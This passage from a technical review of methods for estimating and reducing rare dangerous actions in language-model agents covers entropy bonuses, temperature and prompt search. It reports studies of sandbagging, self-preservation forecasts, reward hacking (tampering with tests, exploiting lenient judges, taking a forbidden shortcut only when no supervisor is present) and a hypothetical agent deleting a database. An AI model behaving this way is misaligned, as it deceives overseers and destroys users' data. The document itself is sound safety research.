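for some constant $k$. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of 1 in 100 million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, then each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros. The worst of 10,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 100, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 10.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from results on 900, came within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. They are also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to rank highest.

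The same study forecast power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere, across 100,000 system prompts. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the model only chose between two actions described in a multiple-choice question. An agent might choose differently when it has real tools and has to reach the decision by itself.

Another approach is to search for prompts that cause failures. This leaves the policy unchanged but can distort the inputs. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too unusual to occur in practice and miss others by trying the wrong prompts.

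*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that keeps track of how unusual its prompts are. The search draws prompts from a defined random process, keeps the ones that produce the worst responses, generates similar ones, and repeats. If 10% of prompts pass each stage, a failure that appears after four stages has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

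Eshra and colleagues used this method to find prompts that caused extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 model calls. It worked on closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it needs only prompts and responses. But the random process assembles prompts from individual tokens, so the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but, as they acknowledge, don't estimate how often such responses occur in deployment.

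For the rarest events, a search over prompts may find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) avoid this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* by searching over the model's internal activity, which can be changed in small steps. In tests on models with one to four layers, this often gave better estimates than earlier methods. It also introduces a new kind of distortion, because the search relies on an approximate description of normal activity and may settle on states that no real prompt produces.

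### How the methods compare

Of these methods, only high temperature has been tested extensively on multi-step agents, and those tests measured whether the agents still worked, not whether they acted dangerously. The closest test of another method is the noise study in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where one of the two models underperformed only on hacking puzzles that require tools. Logit path extrapolation has been tested only on single replies, though its developers suggest it could work on conversations with several turns.

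A tester who has an earlier or less safe version of the model should probably start with amplification or mixing, because both can produce many readable failures with little compute. Without a second version, Weighted Ensemble distorts the agent least when looking for failures that develop in stages. A modest increase in temperature is easier to set up than any of these methods and may be enough for short tasks.

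| Method | Change to the deployed policy | What the tester needs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | Makes unlikely tokens of every kind more likely | Control of the temperature | Chat replies; coding and hacking agents |
| Weighted Ensemble | None | A way to pause and copy runs, and a sign of which are heading for failure | Short stories and single chat replies |
| Model diff amplification | Exaggerates one stage of training | Logits from before and after that stage | Single chat replies |
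| Logit path extrapolation and ALE | Adds the tendencies of a less safe version | Logits from both versions | Single chat replies and short code |
| Noise | Alters weights or internal activity at random | Access to the model's internals | Questions, mathematics and a study that included tool use |
| Forecasting from many prompts | None | Many realistic prompts and a probability for each | Single replies and multiple-choice questions |
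| Searching over prompts | None, but the prompts may be unrealistic | Prompts and responses | Single replies |

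## What does an entropy bonus do to a trained agent's rare actions?

An entropy bonus raises the probability of low-value actions, and the worst ones gain the most proportionally. A higher temperature has a similar effect, but the bonus acts during training, so the agent also adapts to its own randomness. It may learn to avoid dangerous situations, or to prefer situations where many actions score about equally well. Its rare failures can then differ from those of an agent trained without the bonus. In language models, the ordinary bonus also makes nonsense tokens more likely and has brought little benefit. The language-model experiments described here measured success on mathematics, puzzles and text games, so we have to infer the bonus's effect on dangerous actions.

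### The policy a bonus produces

Training with a bonus of weight $\alpha$ maximizes the expected sum of rewards and entropies:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state, which for a language-model agent is all the text so far. Let $Q(a)$ be the average total that follows from taking action $a$ in a given state. In that state, the best policy maximizes

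$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$$

To find it, compare $\pi$ with the policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{Q(b)/\alpha}$$

Substituting $\ln \pi^*(a) = Q(a)/\alpha - \ln Z$ into the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi) = \alpha \ln Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy, called the soft-optimal policy. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) derives this policy for a more general objective that penalizes moving away from a reference policy. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the penalty becomes the ordinary entropy bonus.

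Suppose the server agent has three options: the best action, a mild mistake that costs 2 points, and a catastrophe that costs 20.

| Action | Odds against the best action, α = 1 | Odds, α = 5 | Probability, α = 1 | Probability, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 1 | 1 | 88% | 59% |
| Mild mistake | 0.135 | 0.67 | 12% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 0.000000002 | 0.018 | 1 in 550 million | 1.1% |

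Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the mild mistake's odds by 5 and the catastrophe's by about 9 million. The catastrophe is still rarer, because the policy gives lower probability to actions with lower learned value.

The accuracy of that ranking depends on the reward. If the reward counts only freed disk space, deleting the database may score higher than clearing the cache. Deletion is then the agent's most likely action, and a larger bonus makes it rarer. If both actions free the same space, they are equally likely at every $\alpha$. The bonus therefore makes bad actions more likely when the reward already scores them low, and a developer is more likely to know about those than about the bad actions the reward fails to penalize.

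### One decision or many

For a single decision, a tester gains nothing by training with a larger entropy bonus instead of raising the sampling temperature. An agent trained at $\alpha = 1$ has logits equal to its $Q$ values plus a constant, so sampling it at a temperature of 5 gives exactly the policy that training at $\alpha = 5$ would produce.

The two methods also match if the developer penalizes KL divergence from a reference model with weight $\beta$. The optimum is then

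$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

This is the policy from training without the bonus, at temperature $1 + \alpha/\beta$. A bonus as strong as the KL penalty is equivalent to temperature 2, so it would produce as much nonsense as that temperature did in the earlier one-token example.

Over several steps the methods diverge, because $Q$ includes what happens later. In a language model, the next state is simply the old text with the new token added, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out. Apart from tool results, all the randomness therefore comes from the policy. The token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole text $y$, and the soft-optimal policy is

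$$\pi(y) \propto e^{R(y)/\alpha}$$

where $R(y)$ is the text's total reward. An action's probability is the sum over all the texts that continue from it, so actions with many good continuations gain. If the right command leaves only one way to finish the task, and a mistake costing 2 points leaves 100 equally good ways, then at $\alpha = 1$ the mistake is 13.5 times as likely as the right command.

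*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two situations. In the first, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 point and the rest lose 20. In the second, every action loses 1 point. The best plan is to enter the first situation and choose one of the actions that earn a point.

With $\alpha = 1$, however, acting precisely leaves little entropy, because actions are numbers between −1 and 1 and the good ones cover a range of only 0.2. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the hopeless situation is worth about $-1 + \ln 2 = -0.3$, which is more than the precise one at $1 + \ln 0.2 = -0.6$. An agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that includes the bonus, learned to enter the hopeless situation, while one trained with PPO, a common algorithm that doesn't need the bonus, learned the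 right choice.

The 20-point loss barely affects this result. In the precise situation, the soft-optimal policy would suffer that loss less than once in 100 million attempts. The bonus made a certain small loss more attractive because the agent could act at random there. Zhang and colleagues proved that traps like this can exist in any task and that further training doesn't remove them. In their simulations, soft actor-critic also failed to fly a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, while PPO succeeded.

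A language model could fall into such a trap only if the software gives earlier actions credit for the entropy of later ones. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model training, uses a loss function that adds entropy separately at each step the model has already reached. Earlier actions get no credit for later entropy, so this kind of bonus shouldn't attract the agent to situations just because they allow more randomness.

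### Learning to stay away from the edge

Randomness during training also changes what the agent learns about danger, even when the agent gets no reward for the entropy of later steps. In cliff walking, a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid next to a cliff and loses 1 point per step. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. During training, 10% of its moves are random.

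Q-learning scores each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, so it learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff, and random moves sometimes send the agent over. SARSA scores each action by what the agent actually does next, including its random moves, so it learns a longer path farther from the cliff.

The detour is worthwhile because the risk of falling accumulates with each step along the edge. If a quarter of the random moves go toward the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. Over ten steps, the chance is 22%, which is an average loss of about 22 points, compared with a few points for the detour.

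The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives learned values for a similar grid, in which going up leads to an area where random moves are very dangerous.

| Training | Value of going right | Value of going up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA, 20% random moves | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |
| SARSA, 10% random moves | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |

Halving the randomness sent the agent back toward the danger. The section suggests Q-learning may be the better choice for an agent that won't explore after deployment.

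An entropy bonus should have a similar effect to the random moves in these examples. PPO and GRPO, which developers often use to train language models, resemble SARSA because they score actions using rollouts from the current, random policy. A server agent that often garbles file paths during training could learn to make a backup before every deletion. If the developer then deploys it with less randomness, it may keep the habit, and the failures seen early in training disappear.

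This is a problem for a tester who trains a second, more random copy of an agent to find the original's failures. The original may have learned to edit the live database directly because that is quicker and almost always works. The copy may have learned to avoid the live database because its random mistakes there lost it too much reward. Its remaining failures would come from other parts of the task, so the tester would learn little about how the original's live edits go wrong.

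### Randomness where it costs least

The strongest argument that an entropy bonus makes agents safer is in Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They proved that training with the bonus guarantees a minimum performance when an adversary changes the environment within certain limits, and that those limits widen as the policy's entropy rises.

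The experiments in simulated robot control fit the theory. An agent trained without the bonus learned a single route for pushing a puck to a goal and nearly always hit an obstacle that the researchers added later. An agent trained with the bonus learned many routes and often got around the obstacle. In another task, where a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, the researchers moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimeters in the worst direction, and only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded.

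The guarantee has two limits. To make an agent robust on a given reward, the developer has to train it on a more pessimistic version of that reward, which is hard to calculate in most environments. The bonus also has to be fairly large. When researchers moved the puck partway through a test, only the agent with the largest bonus could handle the bigger shifts.

Another experiment by Eysenbach and Levine shows how the bonus differs from added noise. An agent had to cross a map with penalized areas near the start and open space farther on. An agent trained with the bonus moved almost deterministically past the penalized areas and more randomly afterwards. An agent trained without the bonus, but with the same amount of noise added at every step, could get around a new obstacle but also strayed into the penalized areas.

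An entropy bonus is a poor tool for finding rare failures because it adds the least randomness where the reward penalizes mistakes most. Raising the temperature after training adds randomness regardless of those penalties, so it can expose mistakes near known dangers. The bonus may be better at finding harm that the reward ignores, because the agent loses no reward by varying its behavior there.

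### Why the bonus helps language models so little

Language models choose from so many tokens that nonsense tokens can take up most of the probability and leave little for a dangerous one. This can happen with an entropy bonus as well as with a high temperature, but it is mostly not a problem for robots and games. If the three-action example also had 100,000 nonsense tokens that lose 20 points each, the catastrophe's probability at $\alpha = 5$ would fall from 1.1% to about 1 in 100,000.

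Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, makes a general version of this argument. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, responses of up to $L$ tokens and $K$ optimal responses, the bonus adds a term to the limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one:

$$\alpha\,(L \ln V - \ln K)$$

This is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the number of possible responses divided by the number of optimal ones. It grows with vocabulary size and response length, and shrinks when there are more optimal responses. In a toy task with 100,000 actions, the ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only 5 or 1 were.

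Shen's remedy, a clamped bonus, drops the least likely quarter or third of the tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest and computes their entropy. It raises the bonus's weight when this entropy falls too low and reduces it when the entropy gets too high. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
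|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| With the ordinary bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| With the clamped bonus | 46.8% | 64.4% |

The clamped bonus did better, but the theory may not explain why. If the software drops a third of a 150,000-token vocabulary, $\ln V$ falls only from 11.9 to 11.5. Most nonsense tokens remain, as does a dangerous token with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Huang and colleagues focus on response length. If the bonus moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to invalid tokens at every step, a response of $L$ tokens has a $(1-\varepsilon)^L$ chance of containing none of them. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and less than 2% for 4,096.

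They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three bonus weights and different limits on response length. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the mildest bonus, with a weight of 0.0001, improved accuracy when responses were limited to 32 tokens but not when they were limited to 512. The strongest, at 0.01, reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to zero, at 512. On competition mathematics, mild bonuses still improved accuracy at 512 tokens, but every bonus reduced it once the limit reached 4,096.

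The leak plausibly explains the collapse under the strongest bonus, but the evidence that it does harm under mild bonuses is weaker. With a weight of 0.001 and up to 8,192 tokens, the small model lost only 0.4 points on mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.14. The researchers tested the models with top-p at 0.7, so a small leak would hardly affect the test answers directly. It could still have done harm during training, which used no truncation. The leak might therefore affect an agent deployed without truncation more than these scores suggest.

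To keep the bonus from shifting probability to unlikely tokens, Huang and colleagues compute entropy only over a "trust region" of likely tokens, such as those that together have 99% of the probability. This raised the small model's Countdown accuracy from 64.1% to 67.0%. But if one token alone has 99%, it is the only token in the region and the bonus has no effect. If a safe token is nearly certain, the bonus therefore does nothing to raise the probability of a dangerous token at 1 in 10,000, which is the kind of token that a search for rare actions needs to find.

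The rarest actions are also an exception to the rule that probabilities in the tail follow learned value, because the reward can penalize only actions that the agent samples during training. If a dangerous action occurs once in a billion rollouts, a training run of a million rollouts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. But the ordinary entropy bonus covers the whole vocabulary at every step, so it can raise an action's probability even if the reward has never lowered it.

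### Entropy as a measure of hidden risk

Without an entropy bonus, training often makes a language model's entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO on mathematics. As entropy fell, responses became less varied. The model also became overconfident, giving higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and its probabilities distinguished between the two less well. An entropy bonus reduced the overconfidence, and a negative bonus, which rewards low entropy, made it worse.

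The bonus's weight is hard to choose, since a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. Jin and colleagues therefore used an adaptive bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and ended up higher than without the bonus, so a model can get better without losing its randomness.

Other training choices also affect entropy. PPO and GRPO limit how much one update can change a token's probability. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% kept entropy from collapsing without a bonus, because unlikely tokens that led to good answers could gain more probability. Less varied training data made the collapse worse. A developer can therefore change an agent's rare actions without using an entropy bonus.

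Entropy is a poor predictor of an agent's performance. During training, its correlation with accuracy was −0.89 on a coding test and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. It should be an even worse predictor of rare dangerous actions, because an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0009 to the entropy, compared with a total of 0.44 for the server agent's choice between three tokens. Two agents could have almost the same entropy even if only one of them ever deletes the database.

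In long agent tasks, a bonus is also hard to target at particular turns. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on text games that can take more than 30 turns and give a reward only at the end. They gave early turns a larger bonus than late turns, but entropy at both stages stayed nearly the same as with a uniform bonus, because the same weights control every turn. A tester can raise the temperature for just 20 tokens, but has no comparable way to confine a bonus to one decision.

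A bonus can still help such agents if it keeps entropy steady. Xu and colleagues added a penalty for entropy that strayed too far from its average over earlier training. In a game about science experiments, average success rose from 38.4% to 96.8% with PPO, but only from 81.6% to 83.8% with GRPO. Much of the PPO gain may therefore come from stabilizing an unstable training run.

### Predicting failures from weaker versions

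Testers can use a less reliable version of an agent to decide where to look for a more reliable version's failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 training attempts, the typical humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, so ordinary testing could take more attempts than training had.

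The researchers trained a second network to predict failure from the starting conditions. It learned from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. For the humanoid, it learned from versions with various amounts of noise in their movements. To test the final humanoid, the researchers drew 10,000 starting poses and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.

| Task | Typical attempts to find a failure, random testing | With the predictor | Typical reduction |
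|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

With importance weights, the same predictor estimated failure rates to within a factor of three using 14 times fewer attempts for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. Every failure it found was a real failure of the final agent, because the weaker versions only determined which starting conditions to try.

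The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{failure}) = g(\text{starting conditions}) \times h(\text{agent})$$

Weak agents then provide many examples for learning $g$, the difficulty of each start. The predictor works without $h$, because only the ranking of the starts matters. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

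Rerunning the final humanoid from starts that had caused falls in training worked much less well. It typically took about 10,000 attempts to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five humanoids. The agent had learned to handle those poses but still failed from similar ones.

Randomness also accounted for some of the driving failures. Always taking the most likely action, instead of sampling one, cut the failure rate roughly in half. The agent still crashed without sampling noise, so it had other faults too.

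A similar test for language-model agents could run a slightly more random version on thousands of tasks, train a predictor of which ones tend to end in deletion, and then run the deployed agent only on those. This assumes that both versions tend to fail on the same tasks, which is easier to believe for a humanoid, because an awkward starting pose is a problem at any noise level. If most of the random agent's deletions come from garbled commands, the predictor will learn which tasks involve many commands, and those may not be the ones where the deployed agent decides to delete the database.

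## Should high-temperature rollouts be used to train an agent away from dangerous actions?

High-temperature rollouts can help train an agent away from a dangerous action if the reward penalizes that action and the deployed agent would reach the same situation. The agent then gets the penalty far more often during training, and the improvement is larger at the deployment temperature than at the higher training temperature. If the reward doesn't penalize the harm, the agent can instead learn a harmful shortcut through the extra randomness. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments described here trained an agent on high-temperature rollouts and then counted its dangerous actions at the deployment temperature.

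### How often the penalty applies

Reinforcement learning can discourage an action only if the action occurs during training. If the server agent deletes the database in 1 of 10,000 rollouts and each training batch has 1,024 rollouts, only about one batch in ten contains a deletion. A run of 300 batches would contain about 31 deletions. If the rate were 1 in a million, a run that long would have a 74% chance of containing none.

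The penalty also has less effect as the dangerous action becomes rarer. If the dangerous token has a small probability $p$ at a single decision and receives a penalty $c$, the average update lowers its logit in proportion to $cp$. Reducing the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about ten times as long as reducing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

GRPO partly makes up for this by scoring each rollout relative to others on the same task. In a group of eight where only one rollout deletes the database, that rollout scores about −2.5 and the other seven score about +0.35 each. But a group with no deletion still provides no training signal about deletions.

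In the earlier single-step example, raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the dangerous token's probability from 0.01% to 0.20%. At the higher rate, each batch would contain about two deletions.

### Three ways to learn from the same rollouts

A developer who samples from the high-temperature policy $q$ can update the model in three ways, where $p$ is again the deployed policy and $r(y)$ is the reward of rollout $y$:

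| Update | What it improves on average | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| $r(y)\,\nabla \ln q(y)$ | The high-temperature policy | The deployed policy may not improve in the same way |
| $\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,r(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y)$ | The deployed policy | Very noisy for long rollouts |
| $r(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y)$ | Neither, in general | Biased |

The first update trains the agent to do well at the higher temperature. One way to do well at a temperature of 2 is to double every logit, which cancels the temperature exactly. At a temperature of 1, the doubled logits would square the odds between any two tokens, so a token 10,000 times less likely than the safe one would become 100 million times less likely. But doubling the logits would also make the agent more likely to take the dangerous action on any task where that action is already its first choice.

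The second update uses importance weights, which make it correct on average. In the single-step example at temperature 1.5, deletions are 20 times as common, but each counts a twentieth as much. The update therefore discourages deletion as strongly as ordinary training does on average, but with less variation. In long rollouts, the weights can become so uneven that this benefit disappears.

The third update is the easiest to use by mistake. Suppose every action earns a reward of 1, so the agent has nothing to learn. At a temperature of 2, the server agent samples "database" 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% under the deployed policy. Because of this difference, the unweighted update makes "database" more likely. Subtracting the average reward at each step fixes this, and the update then points in the same direction as the first one. GRPO subtracts one average for the whole task, so some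 of the error remains in a long rollout.

Developers still have reasons to raise the temperature in training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of reasoning models, higher rollout temperatures gave lower rewards than a temperature of 0.6 at first but higher rewards later. *Let it Calm* (2025) starts each reply at a high temperature and then lowers it, which keeps most of the text close to the target policy. This worked better than a fixed temperature across several algorithms and model sizes.

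Success in training rollouts doesn't guarantee success under other sampling settings. During one GRPO run in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), accuracy on the evaluation set fell from about 75% to 58.4% while training accuracy stayed high. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between sampling in training and standard decoding, although overfitting to the training problems could produce a similar result.

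### When a tenfold cut becomes a hundredfold cut

In the best case, the agent meets the same decision at both temperatures. Suppose training lowers the dangerous token's logit by $\delta$ relative to the safe token's. Its odds against the safe token then fall by these factors:

$$\text{at temperature } T: \; e^{\delta/T} \qquad\qquad \text{at temperature } 1: \; e^{\delta} = \left(e^{\delta/T}\right)^T$$

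Cutting the odds tenfold at a temperature of 2 therefore cuts them a hundredfold at 1. For the server agent, the odds of "database" against "cache" would fall from 1 in 7.4 to 1 in 74 at a temperature of 2, and from 1 in 55 to about 1 in 5,500 at the deployment temperature of 1.

This also keeps the penalty useful for longer. If nonsense tokens are rare enough to ignore, a token with odds of 1 in a million at a temperature of 1 has odds of 1 in 1,000 at a temperature of 2. A batch of 1,024 high-temperature rollouts would still include about one deletion, while ordinary training would produce one in roughly every thousand batches.

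### Penalties in garbled contexts

The calculation fails if the penalized decision follows text that the deployed agent would never write. In the earlier thick-tail example, only about 1 in 14,000 rollouts got through 100 tokens at a temperature of 1.5 without a nonsense token, so nearly all the penalties would come from garbled contexts. If the agent deletes the database because of its own false note, the penalty teaches it what to do after such notes. If a stray space caused the deletion, the penalty lowers the probability of a typing error that was already very unlikely at deployment.

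Training in one context can still change behavior in another, because both use the same weights. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for this effect:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y'}\big[r(x',y'),\ K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $N$ is the number of contexts. $K$ measures how much a small update that makes $y'$ more likely in context $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely in context $x$. If $x$ is a clean context and $x'$ a garbled one, penalizing deletion in $x'$ makes deletion less likely in $x$ only when the probabilities of the two deletions depend on the weights in similar ways.

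Li and colleagues tested this on a tiny model that multiplies single-digit numbers. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training cut the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, although one of the ten runs accounted for much of that. In a control model with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems sharing an accepted wrong answer made almost no difference. In the original model, penalizing an answer on problems where the checker rejected it had therefore also made it less likely on the problem where the checker accepted it.

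This is encouraging for a developer whose penalties come mostly from odd contexts, but the effect isn't reliable. At the two highest learning rates, wrong answers became more common even when each was accepted for only one problem. Multiplication problems also resemble one another far more than a garbled server log resembles a clean one, so an agent could learn to be careful only when its context looks strange.

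A developer can avoid much of this problem by replaying the decision from a clean context, as described earlier, and training on the results. If the deletion is still too rare to appear, the developer can lower the probability of the known command without waiting for the agent to sample it.

### Safety training on varied failures

Hajra and colleagues tested whether a more varied set of failures makes better training data. They collected harmful replies using three methods, with 64 replies per prompt for each: ordinary sampling, their own search for dissimilar replies, and diverse beam search, which builds several replies together and discourages them from sharing tokens. They then fine-tuned a model with GRPO, using the harmful replies as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. The table shows how often at least one of 64 ordinarily sampled replies to a prompt was harmful after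 fine-tuning.

| Source of the harmful training replies | Prompts with a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Ordinary sampling | 36% |
| Search for dissimilar replies | 24% |

Hajra and colleagues attribute the better result to broader coverage of failures. It could also come from the number of failures found, since their search usually found harmful replies on more prompts than ordinary sampling did. They don't mention separate test prompts, so some of the improvement may be on prompts the model had trained on. They also report only attack success for these models, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on that measure.

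The experiment is only indirect evidence about temperature, because both the ordinary sampling and the search used a temperature of 1. It supports training on varied failures. Raising the temperature is one way to get more variety, but some of what it adds is nonsense.

Agents are also harder to correct than chat models. When a chat model answers a harmful request, the better response is obviously a short refusal. When an agent deletes a database, it should usually have continued the task in a safer way instead, which the developer has to specify or the agent has to find. Penalizing a rollout of 100,000 tokens also makes the harmless actions in it less likely, unless the training method can identify the few tokens that caused the harm.

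### Training on failures nobody can explain

So far, someone has had to judge whether a failure reflected a real tendency of the model. One argument for skipping that judgment was originally made about adding noise to a model's weights or activations. Suppose a noisy model writes code with a severe security hole, and nobody can tell whether the noise exposed a real tendency or simply produced a strange output. The developer penalizes the output anyway, keeping the same noise in place during the update.

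If the noise exposed a real tendency, training may reduce the bad output most easily by weakening that tendency, which would also help without noise. If the noise created the output, training should mostly make the model more resistant to noise, which does little harm, so nobody would have to label the two cases before training. For temperature, the equivalent is the first update in the earlier table, which differentiates the high-temperature policy itself.

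The argument works only if the easiest change for the model to learn is to lose the dangerous tendency, which isn't guaranteed. The model could instead become resistant to the noise and keep the tendency. With temperature, it could do this by sharpening its logits. The dangerous action would then disappear from high-temperature tests even if it remained the agent's first choice on some unusual task, and the developer could no longer use those tests to find it.

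The argument also applies less well to temperature than to noise. Noise changes the model's internal computation, so it might disrupt whatever keeps a tendency hidden, whereas temperature affects that computation only through the sampled text.

The evidence on noise is weak too. In the 2025 experiments with a model whose mathematical ability was hidden behind a password, adding noise during repeated rounds of training never clearly helped recover the ability. Those experiments tested recovering a hidden skill, which may be harder than suppressing a bad habit. A more direct test would be to plant a backdoor in a model, train against the bad outputs that appear under noise or high temperature, and then use the trigger to check whether the backdoor remains.

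### When the reward misses the harm

All of this assumes that the reward penalizes the dangerous action. If the reward counts only freed disk space, a high-temperature rollout that deletes the database may earn the highest score in its batch. Training would then reinforce the deletion, and a tenfold rise in its odds at a temperature of 2 would mean a hundredfold rise at a temperature of 1.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show why the sampling rate matters. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accepted empty answers such as a lone opening brace. Before training, the researchers estimated how many rewarded responses each loophole would earn per batch:

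$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{chance of sampling the loophole} \times \text{chance that the judge accepts it}$$

$N$ is the batch size, here 256. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. The loophole the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began, and exploitation never became frequent for loopholes with an exposure below about 1.9 in these runs.

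The researchers raised the loopholes' sampling rate by planting them in earlier training data, but a higher temperature could have a similar effect. A loophole that the judge always accepts and the model samples once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of 0.026. At a temperature of 2 with no nonsense tokens, its sampling rate would rise to about 1% and its exposure to 2.5. With the thick nonsense tail from the earlier example, its exposure would peak at about 0.75. Depending on the tail, a higher temperature could therefore determine whether a loophole stays dormant or takes over.

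High temperatures could also make honest work less competitive. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a response that used a loophole was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Their formula gives each rewarded response a score of 0.54 if six of eight responses earn the reward, and 2.47 if only one does. High temperatures can turn an easy task into a hard one by making long, careful solutions fail, but a one-token loophole needs no coherent work.

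It is less clear how rare a loophole can be and still spread. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes rewarding a 1-billion-parameter model for using secretly chosen words in stories about a forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 steps. The company concludes that no hack is too rare to spread, but 0.16% is 16 times as common as 1 in 10,000.

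In other experiments, models often didn't discover loopholes by themselves. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could earn a reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the test. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. After fine-tuning on data in which 1.2% of examples involved cheating, several of the other models began to cheat within 100 steps.

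One of the agents ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles under greedy decoding and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Once training has made a harmful shortcut the usual behavior, a higher temperature makes it less common, so a tester can find the shortcut without raising the temperature.

More randomness may also be too crude to find elaborate exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent playing the computer game NetHack that had to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent instead made itself hallucinate, so that something beside it looked like the Oracle and the game's checker counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had missed this trick. This agent's reward model, distilled from a language model's judgments of progress, guided its exploration far better than random moves would.

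In the most direct test of an entropy bonus, the bonus neither prevented exploits nor made them worse. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds. In one, the agent lost points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor was present, although the shortcut always counted as a violation in the hidden safety score. The agents learned to take the shortcut. A bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the exploits unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 made the output incoherent.

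These exploits were among the first things the agents tried, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare ones. It does show the limits of exploration when the reward is wrong. Prompting the agents to look for alternatives delayed the shortcut, but they returned to it because it gave a higher reward.

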